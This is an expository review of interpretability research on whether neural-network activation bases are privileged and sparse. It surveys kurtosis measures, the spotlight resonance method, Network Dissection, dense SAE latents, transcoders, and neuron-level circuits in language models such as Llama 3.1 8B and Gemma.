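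Their version of kurtosis first computes each coordinate's root mean square over all inputs, and then the kurtosis of those n values without subtracting their mean. It is 1 for the layer with five random active coordinates, because all coordinates are equally active over many inputs, and over 200 for the other two layers. If kurtosis per token is high but this version is close to 1, a few permanently large coordinates can't explain the high kurtosis per token.

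When measuring the kurtosis of individual neurons, it is best to leave out first tokens with massive activations, because an activation that is massive only on the first token gives its coordinate a very high kurtosis. Vectors of very uneven length also give every coordinate heavy tails, as in the control that Deng and colleagues used. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes this effect, and comparing the kurtosis of the scaled vectors before and after a random rotation shows how much of it depends on the axes. For MLP activations, a network with random weights is a better comparison, because the nonlinearity alone raises the kurtosis.

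Comparing independently trained models might show how far the other coordinates align with the axes. If Adam placed every feature on an axis, the residual streams of two such models might differ only in the order and signs of their coordinates. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) fits the best rotation R between the 512-coordinate residual streams of 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained with different random seeds. R's distance from the identity matrix is within 0.1 percent of the value for a random rotation, and its eigenvalues also match those of a random rotation. McCann concludes that the models' bases differ by an essentially random rotation.

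However, these two tests can't settle whether the axes are special, because a random reordering of 512 coordinates is, on average, almost exactly as far from the identity as a random rotation, and its eigenvalues are also spread nearly evenly around the unit circle. The rows of R would be more informative. Each row of a reordering has one entry of size 1 and zeros elsewhere, so r² is 1, compared with about 326 for a random rotation.

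### Measuring alignment by angle

A different approach is to look at where activation vectors point. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, does this as follows:

1. Choose two directions of the basis in question, b₁ and b₂, and consider the plane that contains them.
2. Turn a direction d through a full circle in that plane. If b₁ and b₂ are at right angles, d = b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ.
3. At each angle θ, count the fraction of activation vectors whose cosine with d is at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. These vectors lie in a cone around d, like dust in a spotlight.
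4. Repeat for other pairs of directions.

If the vectors cluster around the basis directions, the fraction rises each time d passes a basis direction, and if they cluster between the basis directions, it rises when d is between them. The fraction stays flat if the vectors are spread evenly across directions. This measurement gives more detail than kurtosis, which combines all coordinates into one number.

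Bird used the method to test whether a nonlinearity can privilege a basis by itself. Bird trained small autoencoders on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or everyday objects (CIFAR), using gradient descent with momentum, without Adam or normalisation. The networks' nonlinearities acted along directions that seldom matched the standard axes. Bird measured a layer with no nonlinearity in front of it, so that the nonlinearity couldn't directly distort the measured activations.

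After training, but not before, the activation vectors clustered around the directions that the nonlinearity used. Bird ran the same analysis in a ten-neuron network with random directions and with the standard axes, and neither gave a comparable signal. In a larger network, the fraction of images inside the cone peaked at around 90 percent in some planes but stayed close to zero in many others. With some less common arrangements of directions, the vectors gathered between the privileged directions instead of along them.

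The nonlinearity can therefore privilege a basis without Adam, at least in small networks. This supports treating the neuron basis of an MLP layer differently from the axes of the residual stream.

Bird also found a few neurons that seemed to respond to recognisable content, such as sky and water, vehicles or eyes. These examples are preliminary, and Bird picked them by hand.

The threshold determines what kind of sparsity the method can detect. When d points along an axis, the absolute value of its cosine with an activation vector is the square root of that coordinate's share of the vector's energy. A threshold of 0.9 therefore counts only vectors with at least 81 percent of their energy in one coordinate. If a vector's energy is split equally among five coordinates, its cosine with each of those axes is about 0.45 in absolute value, and the method would miss the alignment.

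In a wide layer, a much lower threshold can work. If 92 of 3,072 neurons are active with equal activations, the cosine with each active axis is 0.104. A random direction would have about a one in 70 million chance of exceeding a threshold of 0.1. A coordinate that is large on every token would also produce a strong signal, as it does with kurtosis, but only in planes that include its axis. Plotting the planes separately would therefore show that a single coordinate is responsible.

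## Whether sparsity in a basis makes its neurons interpretable

We can't tell whether a person could describe what a given neuron responds to just from knowing that the basis is privileged or that activations in it are sparse. A privileged basis is one that differs from random ones, and a sparse activation vector has only a few large coordinates. Researchers first argued about this for image classifiers, years before most of the measurements on language models.

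### Single units and random directions

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that individual units in the later layers of image networks were no more meaningful than random combinations of units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues called this the default assumption in *Network Dissection* (2017) and set out to test it. If the assumption were right, rotating a layer's activations would change which concepts line up with individual units, but not how many do.

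They needed an automatic way to decide whether a unit matches a concept. In the convolutional layers they studied, each unit has a separate activation at every position of a grid laid over the image. The test works as follows:

1. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in a large set of images.
2. Mark the areas where the unit exceeds this level.
3. Compare them with the areas that people have labelled with each of 1,197 concepts, such as flowers, headboards or the colour pink.
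4. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled by the area that is either. If the best-matching concept scores above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for it.

The cut-off is lenient. If a concept covers 2 percent of the total image area, a unit can pass with about 19 percent of its marked area on the concept, compared with 2 percent by chance. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not how networks rank against each other. They also asked people to check the labels. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters found 71 percent of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91 percent of labels written by humans.

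In the main experiment, they applied a random rotation Q to the 256 units of that layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise types of places. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. They also rotated the layer step by step, using fractional powers of Q. For example, if Q turned a plane by 90 degrees, Q^0.2 would turn it by 18 degrees. The further they rotated the layer, the fewer concepts had a detector.

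The rotation did not reduce the network's ability to classify images, because the next layer can undo it. Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretability is distinct from discriminative power and needs to be measured separately.

One objection is that the experiment used few rotations, on one layer of one network. More random rotations of that layer would probably give similar results, because in 256 dimensions nearly every random rotation mixes each unit with many others. But this mixing also makes random rotations a weak comparison. The experiment is good evidence that the neuron basis was better than a random one, but it doesn't show whether the neuron basis was better than one found by searching.

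The experiment also did not isolate the effect of sparsity. A random rotation makes activations denser and mixes the concepts, so sparsity and interpretability could both decrease without one causing the other.

### Sparse without meaning, and readable without sparsity

Two made-up cases show that sparsity and interpretability don't have to occur together. In the first, we divide 10,000 inputs at random into 100 groups of 100 and give each group its own neuron, which outputs 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for all others. Every activation vector has r = 1 and a Hoyer measure of 1. Each neuron fires on 1 percent of inputs and has a kurtosis of 98 across them. A random rotation would raise r to about 8, so the basis is also clearly privileged.

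The activations are as sparse as possible by any measure, but the neurons are meaningless. The only way to describe a neuron is to list its 100 inputs, and the list doesn't help predict which new inputs should belong to it.

In the second case, a coordinate equals the position of the current token, so it runs from 1 to 1,024 over a 1,024-token text and is active on every token. Computed across these tokens, r² is about 768, or 75 percent of the tokens, which is denser than Gaussian noise at 64 percent. Yet one short sentence describes the coordinate completely and lets us predict its value on any new text.

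Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found real directions much like the second case. They studied SAEs for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and called a latent dense if it was active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Many researchers had suspected these latents were accidents of SAE training.

To find latents that track position, Sun and colleagues projected the residual stream onto each dense latent's direction, using 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They then rank-correlated this projection with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. For each of these three distances, a few latents had correlations above 0.4 in absolute value. Latents that tracked position in the sentence or paragraph were most prominent before layer 10, while those that tracked position in the whole text appeared throughout the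 model. The paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks that the researchers had inserted only for formatting, so they seem to follow the real structure of the text.

Other dense latents affect the model's output in a simple way. Near the end of the model, 21 of them raise or lower the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter. Of the 100 tokens that one of these latents affects most, 98 begin with R.

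Sun and colleagues also tested whether SAE training creates the density. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, which learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. The density therefore reflects something in the residual stream.

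Still, not every dense latent is interpretable. Some respond to the main topic of the current text, so their meaning changes from one text to the next. About 40 percent of the dense latents in layer 25 lie partly in directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next, and the tokens that activate them show no clear pattern, though one pair of these latents helps control the model's confidence in its predictions. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

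### Neurons that are active alone

Sparsity and interpretability don't always occur together, so any link between them must come from how networks happen to learn. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that neurons are easier to interpret if they are active while the others are inactive.

A ReLU turns two neurons' activations of (3, −2) into (3, 0) and (5, −1) into (5, 0), so the first neuron alone has to represent both inputs. It leaves (3, 2) unchanged, so both neurons represent that input together. A neuron that often has to represent inputs alone may be under more pressure to respond to something coherent.

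Klindt and colleagues tested this on 256 neurons from an early layer of an image classifier. For each neuron, they took the five images that activated it most and measured how similar the images were, using another network trained to score visual similarity. They also computed the correlation between the neuron's activation and the average activation of the other neurons. Neurons with higher correlations had lower similarity scores, as the hypothesis predicts.

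This is suggestive, but not quite a finding about sparsity, because a neuron that fires on half of all images, independently of its neighbours, would count as active alone just as much as one that fires on a few. The similarity score also uses only the top five images and is a rough substitute for human judgement. In the early layers, where it worked best, it predicted people's choices with an AUC of up to 0.71 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

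A second result in the same work is less direct than it looks. Klindt and colleagues mapped the images so that similar ones lay close together, and found that the top images of higher-scoring neurons were closer together on the map. But they built the map from the same kind of similarity that the score measures, so the score and the closeness would be related in any case.

They also searched for better directions by clustering activation vectors. The directions of the cluster centres scored higher than the neurons did, although the neuron basis had scored higher than random rotations in *Network Dissection*. An untrained copy of the network also showed a gap, so training can't fully explain it.

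### Features spread over many neurons

SAEs are another way to look for such directions, and one can then check how many neurons each direction involves. Neel Nanda did this in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). He trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the MLP activations of a one-layer language model with 2,048 neurons. He left out the latents that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, which were about 60 percent of the total.

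Each remaining latent has a direction with 2,048 entries, one per neuron. Nanda looked at how the energy of this direction was divided among the neurons:

| Type of direction | Condition | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | top neuron holds over 35% of the energy, next nine under 10% | 3.9% |
| Up to about ten neurons | everything in between | 4.0% |
| Many neurons | top ten neurons together hold under 35% | 92.1% |

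He had expected many more latents to rely on a few neurons. But the kurtosis of almost every direction was well above the Gaussian value, so the neuron basis was privileged.

These results are consistent because one large entry is enough to raise kurtosis. If one neuron holds 10 percent of a direction's energy and the rest is Gaussian noise, the kurtosis is about 23, but the direction still falls in the bottom row of the table. The top ten neurons hold only about 5 percent of a random direction's energy, so even a direction where they hold 30 percent is far from random. A basis can therefore be privileged for nearly every feature even if few features have their own neurons.

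Nanda did not study whether the latents that used fewer neurons were easier to interpret. Of the first eight he examined, six seemed interpretable, and he noted that some interpretable latents were fairly dense. He also could not rule out that the true features are sparser and that the SAE adds noise to them. One reason to take this possibility seriously is that the layer's output has only 512 dimensions, so 1,536 of the 2,048 dimensions of its activations have no effect on the rest of the model. An SAE trained to reconstruct the activations still has to represent those dimensions.

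More recent work suggests that the count also depends on whether one counts features or each time a feature fires. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied transcoders, which are like SAEs but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They looked for transcoder features whose input and output directions both matched those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Nanda's 35 percent share corresponds to a cosine of 0.59 with the neuron's axis, so the two standards are roughly comparable, although they apply to different spaces.

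In the late layers of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, these "neuron features" made up 5.9 percent of the features but 57.9 percent of the activations, because they fired much more often than the others. In the 27-billion-parameter version, they made up 37.1 percent of the features and 82.8 percent of the activations. They were much rarer in early layers. So most features in a dictionary can be spread over many neurons even if most of those active on a typical token are not.

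The neuron features were also more consistent across training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had 32,000 features, about 9,800 appeared in both, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features each, the pair still shared only 22,000, just under half of them neuron features. A feature that disappears when one retrains the transcoder may reflect the transcoder more than the model.

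### Sparsity of causal effect

Instead of asking how many neurons are active, one can ask how many a particular behaviour depends on. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked this about subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of sentence beginnings that differ in whether a noun is singular or plural. There are four templates:

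| First beginning | Verb | Second beginning | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

The measured behaviour, m, is how much higher the model scores the correct verb than the wrong one. A circuit here is a set of neurons that is supposed to account for m. To find one, Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect on m, averaged the estimates over 300 pairs and kept the k neurons with the highest values. They tested the circuit on 40 new pairs by setting all the other neurons to their average activations. The result is the circuit's faithfulness:

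faithfulness = (m with the circuit alone − m with no neurons) / (m for the full model − m with no neurons),

where "no neurons" means that every neuron is at its average. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 with no neurons and 3.8 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95. A second test does the reverse, setting the circuit to its averages and leaving everything else alone. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the same formula should then give 0.

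Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, the vectors that the layer adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the privileged basis of the activations, which the outputs lack because they come after another linear map. A neuron's outgoing weights are usually nonzero in all 4,096 coordinates of the stream, so an effect confined to one neuron before the map can look as dense as (½, ½, ½, ½) after it. Earlier studies that compared SAEs with "neurons" had often used the outputs, which put neurons at a disadvantage.

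With the best method for estimating effects, about 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons (about 0.04 percent) were enough for almost perfect results on both tests. The exact fraction is even smaller, because the circuit counts a neuron separately at each token position.

This doesn't mean that only 200 neurons were active. The estimated effect of a neuron is roughly

(change in its activation) × (rate at which m changes with its activation),

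so a neuron can be very active and have no effect. Take four neurons with activations (5, 5, 5, 5), and suppose that m changes at rates (2, 0, 0, 0). Measured against a baseline of zero, their effects are (10, 0, 0, 0). The activation vector has r² = 4, as dense as possible, while the vector of effects has r² = 1. Another behaviour might have rates (0, 2, 0, 0) and depend on a different neuron. Every behaviour could have a small circuit in a layer whose activations are always dense.

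The experiment also removes much of what makes activations dense. A neuron with the same activation in the "parents" and "parent" sentences has zero effect. A neuron with a large activation on every token, like neuron A in the five-neuron grid, changes little when the test sets it to its average. When Szatkowski and colleagues masked small MLP activations in the same model, they could remove only 52 percent before its accuracy fell noticeably, but they measured accuracy on nine tasks, which require much more of the model than choosing between "is" and "are".

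Arora and colleagues repeated the search using only one sentence from each pair, with a baseline of zero, and MLP activations still gave the smallest circuits. The results were similar when they tested the circuits with the other neurons set to zero instead of to their averages. So the choice of baseline and the use of averages don't explain the whole result, although the task is still narrow.

### How much the attribution method matters

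There are too many possible sets of neurons to remove each one and measure the effect, so researchers estimate effects from gradients. Arora and colleagues compared two methods. Integrated Gradients (IG) moves a neuron's activation in ten steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other, and averages the gradient over those steps. RelP computes a single gradient after replacing the model's nonlinear parts with linear approximations that match the model on the current input.

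RelP treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each SiLU as constants. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed values. For a product ab with a = 2 and b = 3, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 2 × 3 for a and 3 × 2 for b. These add up to 12, twice the actual product, and halving the gradients brings the total back to 6. These approximations affect only the ranking of neurons, because the final test runs the original model.

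The result depended on the attribution method. Neuron circuits were somewhat larger than SAE-latent circuits of similar quality with IG, but this difference disappeared with RelP. RelP helped neurons more than SAEs, since it only slightly improved SAEs for MLP outputs and didn't improve those for the residual stream. Neurons were again competitive with SAEs in the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

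RelP isn't clearly better everywhere, though. On a benchmark where circuits are made up of attention heads and whole MLP layers, its average error was 0.08, the same as that of a simpler gradient method.

Using SAEs as the comparison may also have favoured neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model in which each MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few neurons' vectors, so the correct directions are known. A transcoder learned directions closer to those vectors than an SAE trained on the outputs did, with an average cosine similarity 53 percent higher. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders in larger models, with mixed results. When they kept 10 to 100 units per token to trace how a prediction arises, Google's published transcoders did better than neurons, but another type of transcoder did not. When they replaced an MLP layer with its most active neurons and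 trained a small linear correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, though the rebuilt output vectors were less accurate.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared RelP with a version of IG on six tasks and five models. Of the neurons that appeared in at least one method's circuit for a given task, only 16 percent appeared in both. If the two circuits were the same size, they would share about 28 percent of their neurons. Both circuits can still be useful, since many neurons may do similar jobs, but it would be a mistake to treat either one as the neurons responsible for the task.

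### Whether the same neurons come back

A circuit explains a task well only if the same neurons matter from one example to the next. Li and Subramani built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, keeping the 10 percent of neurons with the largest estimated effects. Typically, only about 4 percent of the neurons in an example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other circuits.

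Removing the recurring neurons hurt performance on the task more than removing the same number of random neurons or removing the neurons for a different task. Li and Subramani conclude that neuron circuits are specific to a task but too fine-grained to describe how the model solves it in general. Their preliminary results suggest that circuits built from learned features have the same problem.

Differences in circuit size, neuron selection and tasks probably explain part of the conflict with Arora and colleagues. Li and Subramani's circuits, at 10 percent of a model's neurons, contain at least 22,900 neurons, over 100 times as many as the agreement circuit. Most of these neurons probably have small effects that vary from example to example. Li and Subramani found low reuse at every size they tried, but the smallest was 1 percent, or more than 2,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues averaged effects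 over examples before choosing neurons, which favours neurons that recur, and all their examples followed fixed templates. Examples of tasks such as answering school science questions have much less in common.

Neurons may also recur for narrower functions than the tasks people think of. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for such functions without choosing tasks in advance. They estimated which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were most influential for each of ten million pieces of text, and searched for groups that were influential together unusually often.

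One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel when the preceding word is "an". Shilov and colleagues tested them on 8,000 texts ending in "an", where the model gave its top prediction an average probability of 0.57. Removing the six neurons changed this probability by 0.42 on average. They then removed all but 10 of the 86,016 neurons in those six MLP layers, keeping the six and four others that are influential on a large share of all texts. The probability changed by only 0.08. The model's other layers ran as usual.

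Thousands of other groups passed similar tests, including an eight-neuron group for addition and a seven-neuron group for copying a name from earlier in the text. But these groups cover a minority of what the model does. For 10.3 percent of new texts, some group of at most 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one MLP layer to the prediction. This was true of at least twelve layers for 3.3 percent of the texts. The remaining texts may involve computations that are not sparse in the neuron basis, or groups that the search missed.

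### From a short list of neurons to an explanation

Someone still has to interpret the neurons in a small circuit. Arora and colleagues traced how a version of Llama 3.1 8B answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method identified 257 neurons, from which they hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying the name of a capital. Changing a group's activations altered the model's answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. In a wider set of such questions, adjusting one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases.

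That is strong evidence that some neurons have clear roles, but the selection leaves out more than 90 percent of the circuit. The researchers also excluded 12 neurons beforehand because they appeared in every circuit at many positions. Connections add to the work of interpreting a circuit. Among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons for the agreement tasks, reaching a faithfulness of just over 0.8 took about 100,000 connections. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

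Some neurons in the agreement circuit are easy to describe, such as one that responds to plural nouns in several languages. Two others would be hard to summarise in a phrase. One has positive activations on the English word "it" and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The other responds positively to the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively to plural verbs and nouns in other languages. All three neurons matter for agreement.

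How clear a neuron looks also depends on which of its activations one examines. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units and tested how well the activating examples could be told apart from others. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but did noticeably worse on examples drawn from the whole range. *Network Dissection* used only the top 0.5 percent of activations and Klindt and colleagues only the top five images, so both examined the activations for which neurons look clearest.

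Neurons were worst at representing specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. In that text, the transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, and the neuron did in almost none. The neurons' activations still distinguished texts with the phrase from texts without it well, with an average AUC of 0.988. A neuron can therefore be good at detecting a phrase even if it responds most strongly to something else.

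Small groups of neurons may be easier to interpret than single neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer respond, and each also responds to unrelated things. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons respond more specifically to the colour. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) builds features directly from groups of neurons, and these features matched SAEs on interpretability benchmarks. The same neurons contributed to several features, so even a complete description of each neuron on its own would miss what the groups represent.
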